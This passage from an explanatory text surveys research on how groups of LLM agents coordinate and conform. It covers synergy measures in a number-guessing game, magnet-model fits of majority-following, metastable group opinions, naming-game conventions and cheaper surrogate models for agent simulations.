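If all ten agents guess the same number, their total is always a multiple of ten, so they cannot hit a target of 203. The total swings between 200 and 210 until some agents guess differently, for example when seven guess 20 and three guess 21.

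Riedl wrote three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a short character description, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The "theory of mind" prompt (named after the ability to reason about what others think) kept the personas and told agents to consider what the others might guess. It also told them to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", so Riedl had partly requested any complementary roles that appeared under this prompt.

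The main experiment used GPT-4.1, with 200 groups of ten for each prompt. Riedl chose that size because 7,150 earlier games with three to fifteen players suggested that it was the hardest set-up. Across those games, each additional player reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent. For the analysis, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into a low half and a high half. The group measure was the total of the guesses minus the target.

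### Two ways to shuffle the record

A score needs a null model, a version of the data with the supposed cause removed. Riedl made null models by shuffling the data in two ways.

The identity shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round. Suppose agent A guesses 12, 8 and 12 while agent B guesses 20, 24 and 20, so that B offsets A. After a shuffle, A might have 20, 8 and 20, and B 12, 24 and 12. The total is still 32 in every round, but the agents no longer have consistent roles. If the real record scores higher than its shuffled versions, the score depends on which agent made each guess, not only on the group's total.

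The time shuffle is meant to break the alignment between agents, but Riedl describes it in two different ways. In the main text, it shifts agents' sequences in time while preserving each agent's own dynamics, so a score higher than those from the shuffled data cannot come from individual habits alone. The appendix instead describes cutting the record into short blocks of rounds and reordering the blocks in the same way for all agents. That procedure also breaks up individual habits, so a higher score would rule out chance but could still come from those habits.

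The difference matters for the pair test because of a known problem with the Williams and Beer definition. Suppose two agents never interact, are equally likely to be high or low, and always repeat their own last choice. Each carries 1 bit about their joint future, and together they carry 2. The definition treats 1 bit as redundant because the agents supply equal amounts of information, even though the information is about different things. Subtraction then leaves 1 bit of synergy between two unrelated agents. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) was among the first papers to criticise the definition, and Liardi and colleagues recount how this case divided the field. Shifting the agents separately would leave the same false synergy in the null model, so it would cancel out when the real record is compared with the null model. Reordering blocks would remove much of it from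 the null model, so the real record would still look synergistic.

### What the groups did

On the pair test, 32 per cent of the GPT-4.1 groups showed detectable synergy between pairs, meaning they scored significantly higher than their shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. The share was 37 per cent with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas and 18 per cent with the theory-of-mind prompt, which was the one that asked for coordination.

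On the whole-minus-parts score, only 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant, fewer than chance would produce, yet pooling all the groups gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. These results can both be true if many groups score slightly above their shuffled versions and very few score far above them. The pooled test would then have detected a weak general tendency towards synergy, but it would not show whether any particular group was synergistic.

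Riedl also reported a corrected score, the real score minus the median of the shuffled ones. After Riedl removed trends over time, the median corrected score was 0.07 bits, and at least a quarter of the groups were below zero. A positive corrected score does not mean that S itself is positive. The highest corrected score was 4.88 bits, but S cannot exceed 1 bit when the group measure has only two values, so the shuffled versions of that group must have had a median below −3.8. The guarantee from Rosas and colleagues applies only when S is positive, so it does not cover a group whose S is negative but higher than the median of its shuffled versions.

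The triplet test separated the prompts more clearly. Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error better than shuffled guesses did only under the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). However, G₃ was around zero, so the third agent added nothing to the best pair. Riedl interprets this as the agents aligning with the common target rather than forming three-way structures. A separate statistical model compared agents' average guesses and how those guesses changed over time. It found stable differences between agents in more groups when the agents had personas, and in still more under the theory-of-mind prompt.

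The evidence that synergy helps a group succeed is weaker. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Groups that fail play for longer, which gives them more time to develop structure, so Riedl measured only the first ten rounds and used statistical weights to compensate for the 23 per cent of groups that finished sooner. By this analysis, the theory-of-mind prompt raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0 to 7.

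Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, personas | Success, theory of mind | Pooled p-value for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

All four models passed the pooled version of the pair test, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose groups mostly swung between guessing too high and too low. Passing the test evidently doesn't show useful coordination. Qwen3's agents instead got stuck on the apparent contradiction that 8 was too low and 9 too high, because they didn't recognize that the other players had changed their guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering, so the Qwen3 results come from a slightly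 different prompt.

### Choices that change the answer

Short records make unrelated things look related. If someone tosses two independent coins twice and estimates their mutual information from those two rounds, the answer is 1 bit a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.25 bits, although the truth is 0. For longer records, the upward bias is roughly

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2)

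where *a* and *b* are the numbers of values the two quantities can take and N is the number of observations. With twenty observations, the bias is about 0.32 bits for a pair of agents and their joint future, which have four values each. For one agent and the group error, with two values each, it is only about 0.04 bits, but S subtracts that small error ten times. Short records therefore tend to inflate synergy in the pair test and lower S. Riedl reduced the bias by adding half a count to every possible outcome, and used the shuffles to estimate what remained.

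Sorting guesses into two bins keeps the number of combinations small but discards detail. The group error is calculated from the full guesses, whereas each agent enters the formula only as "high" or "low". Some of the group's apparent advantage over its individual agents may therefore come from the detail lost in binning their guesses.

Riedl repeated the pair test with three bins, and the results depended on the baseline. With time trends removed, synergy was significant under the plain and persona prompts but not under the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead used a baseline of simulated agents that all follow the same mechanical search, synergy was significant only under the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 0.025). Riedl reasonably considers this second test stricter and a better guide to real coordination, but an analyst who ran only the first would have reported the opposite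 conclusion about which prompts create synergy.

The choice of group measure matters as much. In the parity example with a group of ten, an analyst who recorded only whether ones or zeros were in the majority would find almost nothing. Riedl checked the main results with a second group measure, a weighted combination of the guesses that captures most of their variation. Riedl and Rosas recommend that anyone claiming emergence report at least one alternative measure and one alternative time lag.

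More data cannot settle disagreements about how to define redundancy. Suppose an action happens only if two agents both approve it, and each independently approves half the time. Together their votes carry 0.81 bits of information about the outcome, and each vote alone carries 0.31. One common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas work through another definition, which counts as synergy only what one could disclose about the votes together without revealing anything about either vote. That definition gives 0.31 bits of synergy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. They also collect proofs that several properties theorists want are incompatible, so no future definition can have them all.

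Riedl used the smaller-amount rule as a robustness check and called it conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But the equations imply that when the individual and joint amounts are fixed, every extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy, so the check doesn't protect against overestimating synergy.

### Prediction, influence and cause

All of these quantities measure predictive ability, which is also what Rosas and colleagues mean by "causal" when they apply the word to observational data. Riedl assigned the prompts at random and can therefore say that they changed the measured structure. The effect of synergy on success remains uncertain because nobody randomized synergy itself.

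Synergy can also come from the rules of the game. Suppose nine agents choose "high" or "low", are told which side had the majority, and then each independently pick the opposite side with 60 per cent probability. None of them considers what the others will do, yet S is about 0.02 bits, because the majority depends on all nine choices and every agent is told the result. The feedback in Riedl's game also depends on the total. The scores there stayed above the baseline of mechanical searchers that receive the same feedback, but those searchers have none of the nine agents' randomness. Finding the mechanism requires experiments that change the feedback or which agents can talk to each other.

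*Transfer entropy* is a more familiar tool for tracing influence between two agents. It is the information that A's present action adds about B's next action when B's present action is already known:

T(A → B) = I(A now; B next | B now)

Transfer entropy can provisionally map who affects whom, but it does not show whether the group is more than its members. Rosas and colleagues warn that such conditional measures mix unique information with synergy. If B's next action records whether A and B currently differ, as in the coin example, the transfer entropy is 1 bit even though A's action alone reveals nothing about it. Partial information decomposition can separate the two, but it cannot help with missing data. If an unrecorded news item reaches A one round before B, A will appear to influence B.

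The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues developed a different theory, also called *causal emergence*, which compares a detailed description of a system with a coarser one. For each description, the investigator assumes that the system is equally likely to start in any state, and calculates how much knowing the starting state helps to predict the next. The system shows causal emergence if this value is higher for the coarser description.

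Suppose a group has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random to one of those three, and in state 4 it stays put. The description that uses all four states gives 0.81 bits. An investigator who merges the first three states into "unsettled" and calls the fourth "settled" can predict the next state perfectly, which gives 1 bit.

Rosas and colleagues object that this gain depends on how the theory weights the states. If states are weighted by how often they actually occur, a coarse description can never give more information about the future than the full one. In the example, the gain disappears if "unsettled" gets the combined three-quarters weight of the states it contains, because both descriptions then give 0.81 bits. Rosas and colleagues also object that the theory counts transitions the system may never make, and that it needs exact probabilities for every detailed state. Ten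 agents with 51 possible guesses each have about 10¹⁷ joint states, far more than anyone could test by querying the agents.

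## Measuring how agents respond to the group

A group of fifty agents choosing between two letters has about 10¹⁵ possible states, one for each way of giving every agent a letter. But apart from the random names and their order, a copy in the k-and-z experiment could respond only to how many of the other forty-nine supported k. That number ranges from 0 to 49, so an investigator needs to test only fifty cases. The results form a *response curve*, the measured probability that an agent takes an action as a function of what it sees the others doing.

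### Measuring the curve

The investigator chooses a split, such as 30 names for k and 19 for z, queries the agent many times with fresh names, and counts how often it answers k. Repeating this for other splits gives P(m), the probability of choosing k when the average opinion is m. Here m runs from −1, when everyone supports z, to 1, when everyone supports k. The investigator then finds the values of β and h that best fit

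P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0, so P(m) rises from 0 to 1. The *majority force*, β, sets how steep the S is. If β is 0, the agent ignores the others and picks either option with equal probability. If β is very large, even a slight majority decides the answer. The *built-in bias*, h, shifts the S sideways. An agent with h = 0.2 is undecided at m = −0.2, when its preferred option trails 40% to 60%.

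Converting the probabilities into log-odds turns the S into a straight line, which is easier to fit:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = 2β(m + h)

Suppose an agent chooses k half the time when k trails by 40 to 60 (m = −0.2), and 69 per cent of the time when the sides are even (m = 0). The log-odds rise from 0 to 0.8 as m rises by 0.2, so 2β is 4 and β is 2. The agent is undecided at m = −0.2, so h is 0.2. In practice, two splits are too few. With 200 answers at each, chance would leave β uncertain by about 0.5, so investigators query the whole range of splits.

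De Marzo and colleagues measured the curve for ten models in their k-and-z study. They swapped the labels at random, which removed the small bias towards one letter. The formula with h = 0 fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities.

A response curve depends on the prompt as well as the model. For Llama 3 70B, tanh did not fit the curves well for two of the five wordings tested. Who the other agents are said to be also matters. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a related experiment in which models compared the lengths of lines. They made no mistakes alone, but began to give wrong answers when told that a group had done so, and did this more often when the group was made up of "scientists" than "kids". To predict a live system, an investigator therefore has to query its agents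 with the prompts they will receive there.

### The magnet model

Physicists have used the same formula for about a century to describe magnets. Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, and a simple model lets it point only up or down. Spins have less energy when they line up, while heat knocks them about at random. In the *Curie-Weiss model*, every spin responds to the average direction of all the others, m. (In the better-known *Ising model*, spins sit on a grid and respond only to their nearest neighbours.) In suitable units, an up spin has energy −m and a down spin has energy +m. The probability of each direction is proportional to e raised to the power of −β times its energy, where β is high when the magnet is cold. So

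P(up) = e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(−βm)) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

This is the response curve with no bias. If agents answer with the same probabilities as spins, the mathematics of magnets applies to them, even if language models have no physical energy or temperature.

To get from one agent to the group, consider what happens when a randomly chosen agent answers again. Count support for k as +1 and support for z as −1. The agent's old opinion is m on average, and its new one is P(m) − [1 − P(m)], which equals tanh(βm). Over a round in which each agent answers about once, the group's average opinion therefore moves at the rate

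tanh(βm) − m

It stops moving when the two terms are equal:

m* = tanh(βm*)

An even split, m* = 0, always satisfies this equation, but it may not last. For small x, tanh(x) is close to x, so near an even split the rate is about (β − 1)m. If β is below 1, the rate has the opposite sign to m and small majorities shrink, while if β is above 1, they grow.

Majorities grow only up to a point. Suppose β = 1.5. When the group's average opinion m is 0.5, agents who answer again have an average opinion of tanh(0.75), or 0.64, so the majority grows. When m is 0.95, their average is only 0.89, so the majority shrinks. It stops changing at m* ≈ 0.86, where about 93 per cent of agents are on one side.

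### From a large majority to full agreement

Even a strong majority force leaves a few agents out of line, and their number grows with the group. When β is large, m* is about 1 − 2e^(−2β), so the average number of dissenters in a group of N agents is

N(1 − m*)/2 ≈ N e^(−2β)

Full agreement becomes likely when this number falls to about one, which happens at β ≈ (ln N)/2. The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000.

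| Majority force β | Settled opinion m* | Average dissenters among 50 | Average dissenters among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 25 (no lasting majority) | 500 (no lasting majority) |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 3.5 | 71 |
| 2.0 | 0.96 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 3.5 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

A group can still reach full agreement below the threshold if all the dissenters happen to switch at once. The average wait for this grows exponentially with the group size N, whereas above the threshold the time to agree grows only as the logarithm of N. The threshold is approximate. De Marzo and colleagues derived it by estimating when ordinary fluctuations are large enough to close the gap between m* and 1, and they dropped a constant that would raise the threshold to 2.30 for 50 agents and 3.80 for 1,000.

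The three ranges of β explain what the fifty copies did. Claude 3 Haiku's majorities dissolved, while the strongest models always agreed. Llama 3 70B fell in between, building a large majority but not reaching unanimity in the time allowed.

For most of these models, β fell as the list of names grew, while the threshold rose. De Marzo and colleagues defined a model's critical group size as the size at which β equals the threshold. The limits given earlier, from about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B to about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, come from this calculation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, in *Science Advances* in 2026. However, all ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the limits may not apply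 to current models.

The researchers also timed the groups directly. GPT-4 Turbo's times followed the magnet model with β = 3.75, and the times for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o rose sharply near their critical sizes. Each time is an average of only five runs, except for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents, which was run once.

De Marzo and colleagues report that critical size grows exponentially with a model's score on a general knowledge test, and they compare the sizes with the roughly 200 people in an informal human group. The exponential curve is based on at most eight models. The human comparison is weaker still. As Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, people coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals, whereas these agents saw only a list of choices.

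### Groups that settle on the option they disfavour

Most real choices are between options that a model does not treat as equal, so h is not 0. The group's average opinion then stops moving when

m = tanh(β(m + h))

Suppose h is positive, so that agents favour the first option, but most of the group currently supports the second. Whether the group can stay there depends on whether the pull of the majority can balance the bias. Write the opposing majority as m = −x, with x between 0 and 1, and solve for h:

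h = x − artanh(x)/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This is the bias that an opposing majority of size x exactly balances. It is close to 0 for small majorities, and it falls without limit as x approaches 1, so for β above 1 it has a maximum in between. Setting the derivative, 1 − 1/[β(1 − x²)], to 0 gives the position of the maximum, m_s, and putting that back into the equation gives the largest bias that any majority can hold in check, h_c:

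m_s = √(1 − 1/β)
h_c = m_s − artanh(m_s)/β

For β = 2, m_s is 0.71 and h_c is about 0.27. If the bias is stronger than h_c, the group always returns to the option its agents favour. If it is weaker, the group can stay for a long time in a *metastable state* that goes against the agents' own bias. In a finite group, chance will eventually end this state.

The agent from the earlier example, with β = 2 and h = 0.2, falls within the limit. It chooses its favoured option 69 per cent of the time when it sees an even split. But a group of fifty such agents can settle with 47 supporting the other option, because an agent that sees a majority that large chooses its favoured option only about 6 per cent of the time. The tipping point is m ≈ −0.43, which means the group tends to stay on the disfavoured side if about 36 or more of the fifty start there. With fewer, it tends to return to the favoured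 option.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, looked for such states with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from tea and coffee to policy questions. By "misalignment" they mean that a group settles on the opposite side from the one it reaches when it starts evenly split. On one politically contested pair, 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B always moved to the same side from an even start. Runs that began with 35 copies on the other side could end on either side, while almost every run that began with 45 there stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the group always settled on renewable energy.

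With the fitted values of β and h, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fall within the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. To check the region's predicted boundary, the researchers took twenty random pairs for each model and started ten runs with 95 per cent of the agents on the disfavoured side. Groups inside the region mostly stayed on that side, while those outside it returned to the favoured side.

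This test is weaker than it may appear, because an agent with no memory that sees the whole list has nothing else to respond to. Running the group therefore largely repeats the queries that produced the curve. The match shows that the fitted formula is accurate enough to predict the group, but not that agents with memories, goals or conversations would behave the same way. The models also answered with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Changing the prompt's wording altered β and h enough to move some pairs across the boundary, so the percentages apply only to one prompt.

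The state of a metastable group depends on its history, which physicists call *hysteresis*. Iron, for example, stays magnetised after the magnet that magnetised it is removed. De Marzo and colleagues produced hysteresis by adding stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, to a group of fifty ordinary ones. On the contested pair, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to its disfavoured side, and the group stayed there after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even adding 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

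The same equations predict how many stubborn agents it takes to tip the group. Let z be the ratio of stubborn to ordinary agents. If all the stubborn agents oppose the favoured option, ordinary agents see an average opinion of (m − z)/(1 + z) instead of m. For fifty ordinary agents with β = 2 and h = 0.2, the favoured state disappears at z ≈ 0.40, or about 20 stubborn agents. Once those agents are gone, three stubborn supporters of the favoured option are enough to bring the group back. The gap between the two numbers is the hysteresis, and it is lopsided here because the bias is already close to the limit. Across models and opinion pairs, the tipping points De Marzo and colleagues observed clustered around the predicted ones, although individual cases varied.

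The agents in these groups have no memory, so the group's history can affect an agent's answer only through the list of current opinions it reads before answering.

### A grid where neighbours hardly matter

De Nobili's *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used a similar method but reached a very different conclusion. Agents were placed on a square grid, and each saw only its four nearest neighbours. Each agent's state was "yes" or "no", and the prompt asked which state it would like to have. De Nobili used three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B, and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

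From the record of updates, De Nobili fitted

ln[P / (1 − P)] = 2(h̃ + J̃k)

where k is the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours, J̃ measures the influence of each neighbour and h̃ measures bias. This is the earlier straight line in different units, with β = 4J̃ and h = h̃/(4J̃). For all three models, bias far outweighed the influence of neighbours. Llama 3.1 8B responded to its neighbours most, with J̃ of about 0.35 and h̃ of about 2.8 at the lowest temperature. In the earlier units, β is 1.4 and h is 2.0. By the fitted line, an agent whose four neighbours all said "no" would still answer "yes" about 94 per cent of the time.

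A grid of such agents reaches near-unanimity with little interaction because they all have the same preference. De Nobili concludes that agreement among copies of one model may carry no more weight than a single copy's answer. Agreement caused by this shared bias looks the same in a log of final opinions as agreement caused by the majority force, but the response curve distinguishes them. Biased agents give the same answer whatever list the investigator shows them, while agents driven by the majority force reverse their answer when the list is reversed.

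De Nobili also tried a standard test from physics. Near the point where an Ising magnet loses its order, the average direction of the spins fluctuates strongly. The peak of these fluctuations, scaled by the number of spins, grows with the side of the grid, L, as L^1.75. Many systems with different details share this exponent, so a match may suggest the same mechanism but does not establish it. The exponents were 1.02 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.75 for Phi-4-mini and 2.01 for Mistral 7B.

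Phi-4-mini's exponent matches the Ising value exactly, but its agents barely responded to their neighbours, so the long-range order behind the Ising value could not have formed. De Nobili calls the match a coincidence and attributes it to how abruptly Phi-4-mini's bias disappears as the temperature rises, measured over a narrow range of grid sizes. This can only partly explain the match, because De Nobili also says that agents that ignore one another should give an exponent of 0.

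The way De Nobili combined the runs may explain the result for Mistral. De Nobili swapped the labels in half of the runs to offset the bias. At a temperature of 1.2, the average opinion was near 1 in the unswapped runs and near −0.5 in the swapped ones. Treating this fixed difference as fluctuation within one system would give an exponent of 2, even if every run were steady.

The grid and the opinion-pair study conflict less than their main results suggest. De Nobili used the labels "yes" and "no", which had a bias too strong for swapping to remove in the k-and-z study. The grid and opinion-pair studies both tested Llama 3.1 8B, which also had a relatively weak majority force and few metastable states in the opinion-pair study. The number of visible neighbours may matter too, because bias weakened in the opinion-pair study as the list got longer, and the grid's list of four is very short.

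Sampling temperature hardly affected the curves in the list experiments but greatly changed the grid's behaviour. This is possibly because a long list with fresh names varies from query to query, whereas an agent with four neighbours receives only a few different prompts, so nearly all its randomness comes from the sampler. A grid of agents choosing between k and z would show how much of the disagreement comes from the labels. De Nobili reports that, in early trials, changing the prompt can dramatically alter the balance between bias and influence.

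### Whether larger groups conform less

The two list experiments found different effects of group size. In the k-and-z study, β fell as the group grew. In the opinion-pair study, the researchers varied the group from 20 to 500 agents for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, and β stayed level or rose slightly while the bias shrank. They suggest that a longer list leaves less weight for the model's own preference. The difference matters in practice because the first result implies that large groups fail to agree, while the second implies that they get stuck on one opinion more easily.

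The studies used different models, labels and prompts, so any of these differences could explain the conflict. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Igor Itkin kept the k-and-z prompt and changed the models. The majority force still declined with group size for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. It stayed at about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 almost always followed even narrow majorities at every group size. Much of the conflict therefore seems to come from differences between the models.

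Itkin argues that the older models misperceive narrow majorities in long lists. When three-quarters of the names supported one letter, every model followed the majority at every size. The older models' response weakened in longer lists only when the split was nearly even, and the response to near-even splits determines whether a small lead grows. When Itkin added the exact count for each letter to the prompt, GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling, while DeepSeek's, which had not been falling, did not change.

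In a control test that complicates this account, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and the model's accuracy did not decline as the list grew longer. Itkin takes this to rule out the longer prompt as the reason the count helped, but the result also suggests that GPT-4o can read a long list well enough when asked to.

The counting results in the k-and-z study are consistent with this. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly named the more common letter in 80 per cent of 501-letter sequences where that letter made up at most 60 per cent of the total. It did so more often than GPT-4 Turbo, although it was far worse at following a majority. A plausible explanation for all these results is that some models can estimate a narrow majority but do so less carefully when the prompt asks which opinion they want to support. If so, supplying the count would help because the models would no longer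 need to estimate the majority themselves.

Itkin and the k-and-z study define critical size differently. Itkin's is the size at which β falls below 1 and the group can no longer sustain any majority, about 900 agents for GPT-4o. The k-and-z study uses the size at which the group can no longer reach unanimity, which is smaller, about 80 agents for the same model. DeepSeek has no critical size by Itkin's definition, but by the k-and-z definition a constant β of 1.9 supports full agreement only up to e^(3.8), or about 45 agents. A larger group would settle with about 97 per cent on one side.

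### Conventions among agents that meet in pairs

Few agents outside an experiment see a list of everyone's opinions. More often, they deal with a few others at a time and keep some record of what happened. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied this situation with the *naming game*. At each step, two randomly chosen agents from a population of 24 each named a letter from a pool of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters but did not mention that the agent belonged to a population.

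All four models tested formed a shared convention, three of them within fifteen rounds. Populations of 200 agents also converged. The experiment did not reward agreement across the whole population, so the convention arose from the agents' attempts to match one partner at a time.

Some letters won far more often than others, although each should have won about equally often if they were interchangeable. Individual preference explains part of this. When the pool contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A first, and the population always settled on it. In the pool of ten, which did not include A, the first choices of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 70B showed no significant preference, yet their populations still favoured certain letters. The same happened with pools of two.

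An agent's first choices show how it behaves with an empty memory, but a bias can enter later. Suppose agents open with Q or M equally often, but after a failed match they repeat Q 60 per cent of the time and M only 50 per cent. Q will tend to win, although no test of agents with empty memories would detect a preference for it. Ashery and colleagues likewise suggest that the collective bias comes from the different histories of success and failure that agents build up. Their evidence does not rule out an initial preference, because a test that finds no significant preference can miss a slight one, and a population can amplify a slight preference into a strong one.

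Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how an agent responds to every possible history. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in 1,365 memory states. For each state, they took the model's scores for the two words as its next output and converted them into probabilities. This requires access to those scores but not the weights. For agents with memory, the resulting table serves as a response curve, and the researchers used it to simulate populations far larger than they could have run directly.

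The simulations covered four models and eleven pairs of words. Interaction sometimes strengthened agents' individual preferences, sometimes reversed them, and sometimes created a preference where agents had been neutral. For one pair, Llama 3.1 agents preferred one word on their own, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. The classic naming game, in which an agent's bias stays fixed whatever it remembers, produces only the strengthening effect.

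Outcomes were also more predictable in larger groups. For one pair of words, the probability that GPT-4o agents settled on the word that usually won was 0.60 in a group of three, 0.72 in a group of ten, 0.98 in a group of a hundred and 1.00 in a group of a thousand, so results from a small group can be badly wrong for a large one. Chance shifts the average opinion of N independent agents by roughly 1/√N, which is 0.58 for three agents and 0.03 for a thousand. The luck of the first few encounters can therefore outweigh a slight lopsidedness in how agents respond when the group is small, but rarely when it is large.

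In the k-and-z study, by contrast, larger groups of most models had more difficulty reaching any agreement. Flint and colleagues stress that agents in that study saw the whole population, whereas agents in their own study met one partner at a time. A critical size measured under one arrangement therefore cannot be applied to the other, even for the same model.

The form of the messages matters as well. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, agents saw their neighbours' opinions either as numbers or as free text. With numbers, a group of neighbours pulled an agent's opinion about three times as strongly as a single neighbour did. With free text, a group tended to have the least effect on the models that had responded most to a single neighbour's number. DeepSeek, for instance, shifted its opinion by 0.43 points for each point of change in a neighbour's number, but a group writing in free text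 hardly moved it. Across fifteen models, the correlation between the two responses was −0.48, and chance would produce one that strong about 7 per cent of the time. This evidence is only suggestive, but it is reason enough to use written messages instead of bare lists of numbers when measuring agents that will converse.

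## Simulating the group

The magnet model predicts a group's behaviour from a single curve because its agents have no memory and all see the same list. When agents have memories, talk only to neighbours or read a feed that changes as they post, there is often no equation to solve. An investigator can still write down a guess about what each agent does, simulate many such agents and record the resulting group pattern. This method is called *agent-based simulation*, and Schelling's stars and zeros were an early example.

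### From a guess to a testable model

Other people can test a simulation only if they can rebuild it. Small omissions from its description matter, because a detail such as whether agents act in turn or all at once can decide the result. In 2006 the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues proposed a standard format for describing such simulations, the *ODD protocol* (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which they later revised. It has seven parts: the model's purpose and the patterns by which to judge it, the entities and their variables, the order of events, the design concepts (such as what agents can sense and where chance enters), the starting state, any outside data, and the full rules of each process.

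The copying model of the German wikis takes only a few lines to describe in this format. Its purpose is to explain why a few pages attract many agents, and its entities are agents and pages. Its main parameters are how often agents start a page instead of copying from the list of recent edits, and the length of that list.

The next step is *calibration*, which means setting the values of the parameters. Investigators can measure a parameter directly, for example by counting how often agents started a page, or they can tune it until the simulated group resembles the real one. If they use a pattern to tune the parameters, they can no longer use that pattern to test the model.

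They then vary the parameters one by one and in combination. If a pattern survives only in a narrow range of values, the explanation depends on the real system falling within that range, which they need to check. Each setting also needs many runs with different random seeds, the starting values for the computer's random number generator. If the results of single runs have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of R runs has a standard error of s/√R, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error.

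As with Moltbook's discussion trees, a match with one pattern does not show that a model has the right rules. In *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems* (2005), Grimm and colleagues recommend comparing the model with several patterns at once, preferably at different scales. In one of their examples, a model of European beech forest that had to reproduce both the mosaic of patches on the ground and the vertical layers of the canopy could also predict features that nobody had used to build it, such as the ages of the canopy trees. The patterns need not be striking, because each one excludes some candidate rules. For the wikis, an investigator could also check how long a page stays busy and how many pages an agent visits.

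### Three kinds of agent

The oldest choice is a rule the investigator writes by hand, such as "move if fewer than half your neighbours are like you". Running it takes very little compute, and it is easy to see why the simulated agents acted as they did. But the rule is a guess, and real agents may follow a different one.

The second choice is to put an LLM in every agent. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) made this approach famous with Smallville, a simulated town of 25 characters. Each character kept a record of its experiences, retrieved the most relevant ones, and periodically summarised them into general reflections. One character started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party. Word spread until 13 of the 25 knew about it, and five came.

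Later simulators differ mainly in what surrounds the agents. In Concordia, a software library that Google DeepMind released in 2023, agents describe in ordinary language what they are trying to do, and a "Game Master", usually also an LLM, decides what happens. Version 2, from 2025, makes the Game Master as configurable as the agents. An LLM Game Master is flexible, but it puts part of the exchange function inside a language model, where the investigator cannot write it down. OASIS imitates X and Reddit, including their recommendation systems, with up to a million agents. AgentSociety places more than ten thousand agents in a simulated city. AgentTorch reaches millions by querying the LLM once for each demographic type and using the same output for everyone of that type.

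The third choice is a *surrogate*, a simple rule with a few parameters fitted to an LLM's decisions. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* gives the costs that make surrogates attractive.

| Agent | Cost | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Almost nothing | Checking whether a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern | The real agents may follow a different rule |
| LLM in every agent | Tens of dollars and tens of hours for one run of a thousand agents | Conversation and behaviour that nobody listed in advance | Few repeats, and results tied to one model and prompt |
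| Surrogate | Often under a dollar to fit, then almost nothing | Many runs, at many group sizes | Loses whatever the fitted rule leaves out |

Detailed worlds cost far more to run than the table suggests. The second Emergence World, a 2026 simulation with only eighty agents, called its models more than 850,000 times and used nearly 50 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Few teams could afford to repeat that a hundred times with new random seeds.

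### A seven-step recipe for surrogates

In the same July 2026 preprint, Itkin sets out a procedure for replacing LLM agents with surrogates:

1. Classify what each agent perceives and remembers. This predicts, before any fitting, how the surrogate's error will change with the size of the group.
2. Screen the group measure. If agents that make no real decisions also produce the pattern, matching it proves nothing.
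3. Collect decisions by giving the LLM the simulation's own prompts across a range of situations.
4. Fit a rule with between two and twelve parameters to those decisions.
5. Work out from the fitted rule how much error will remain in a very large group, and at what size the error will stop shrinking.
6. Run the surrogate group at many sizes, including sizes far beyond the original.
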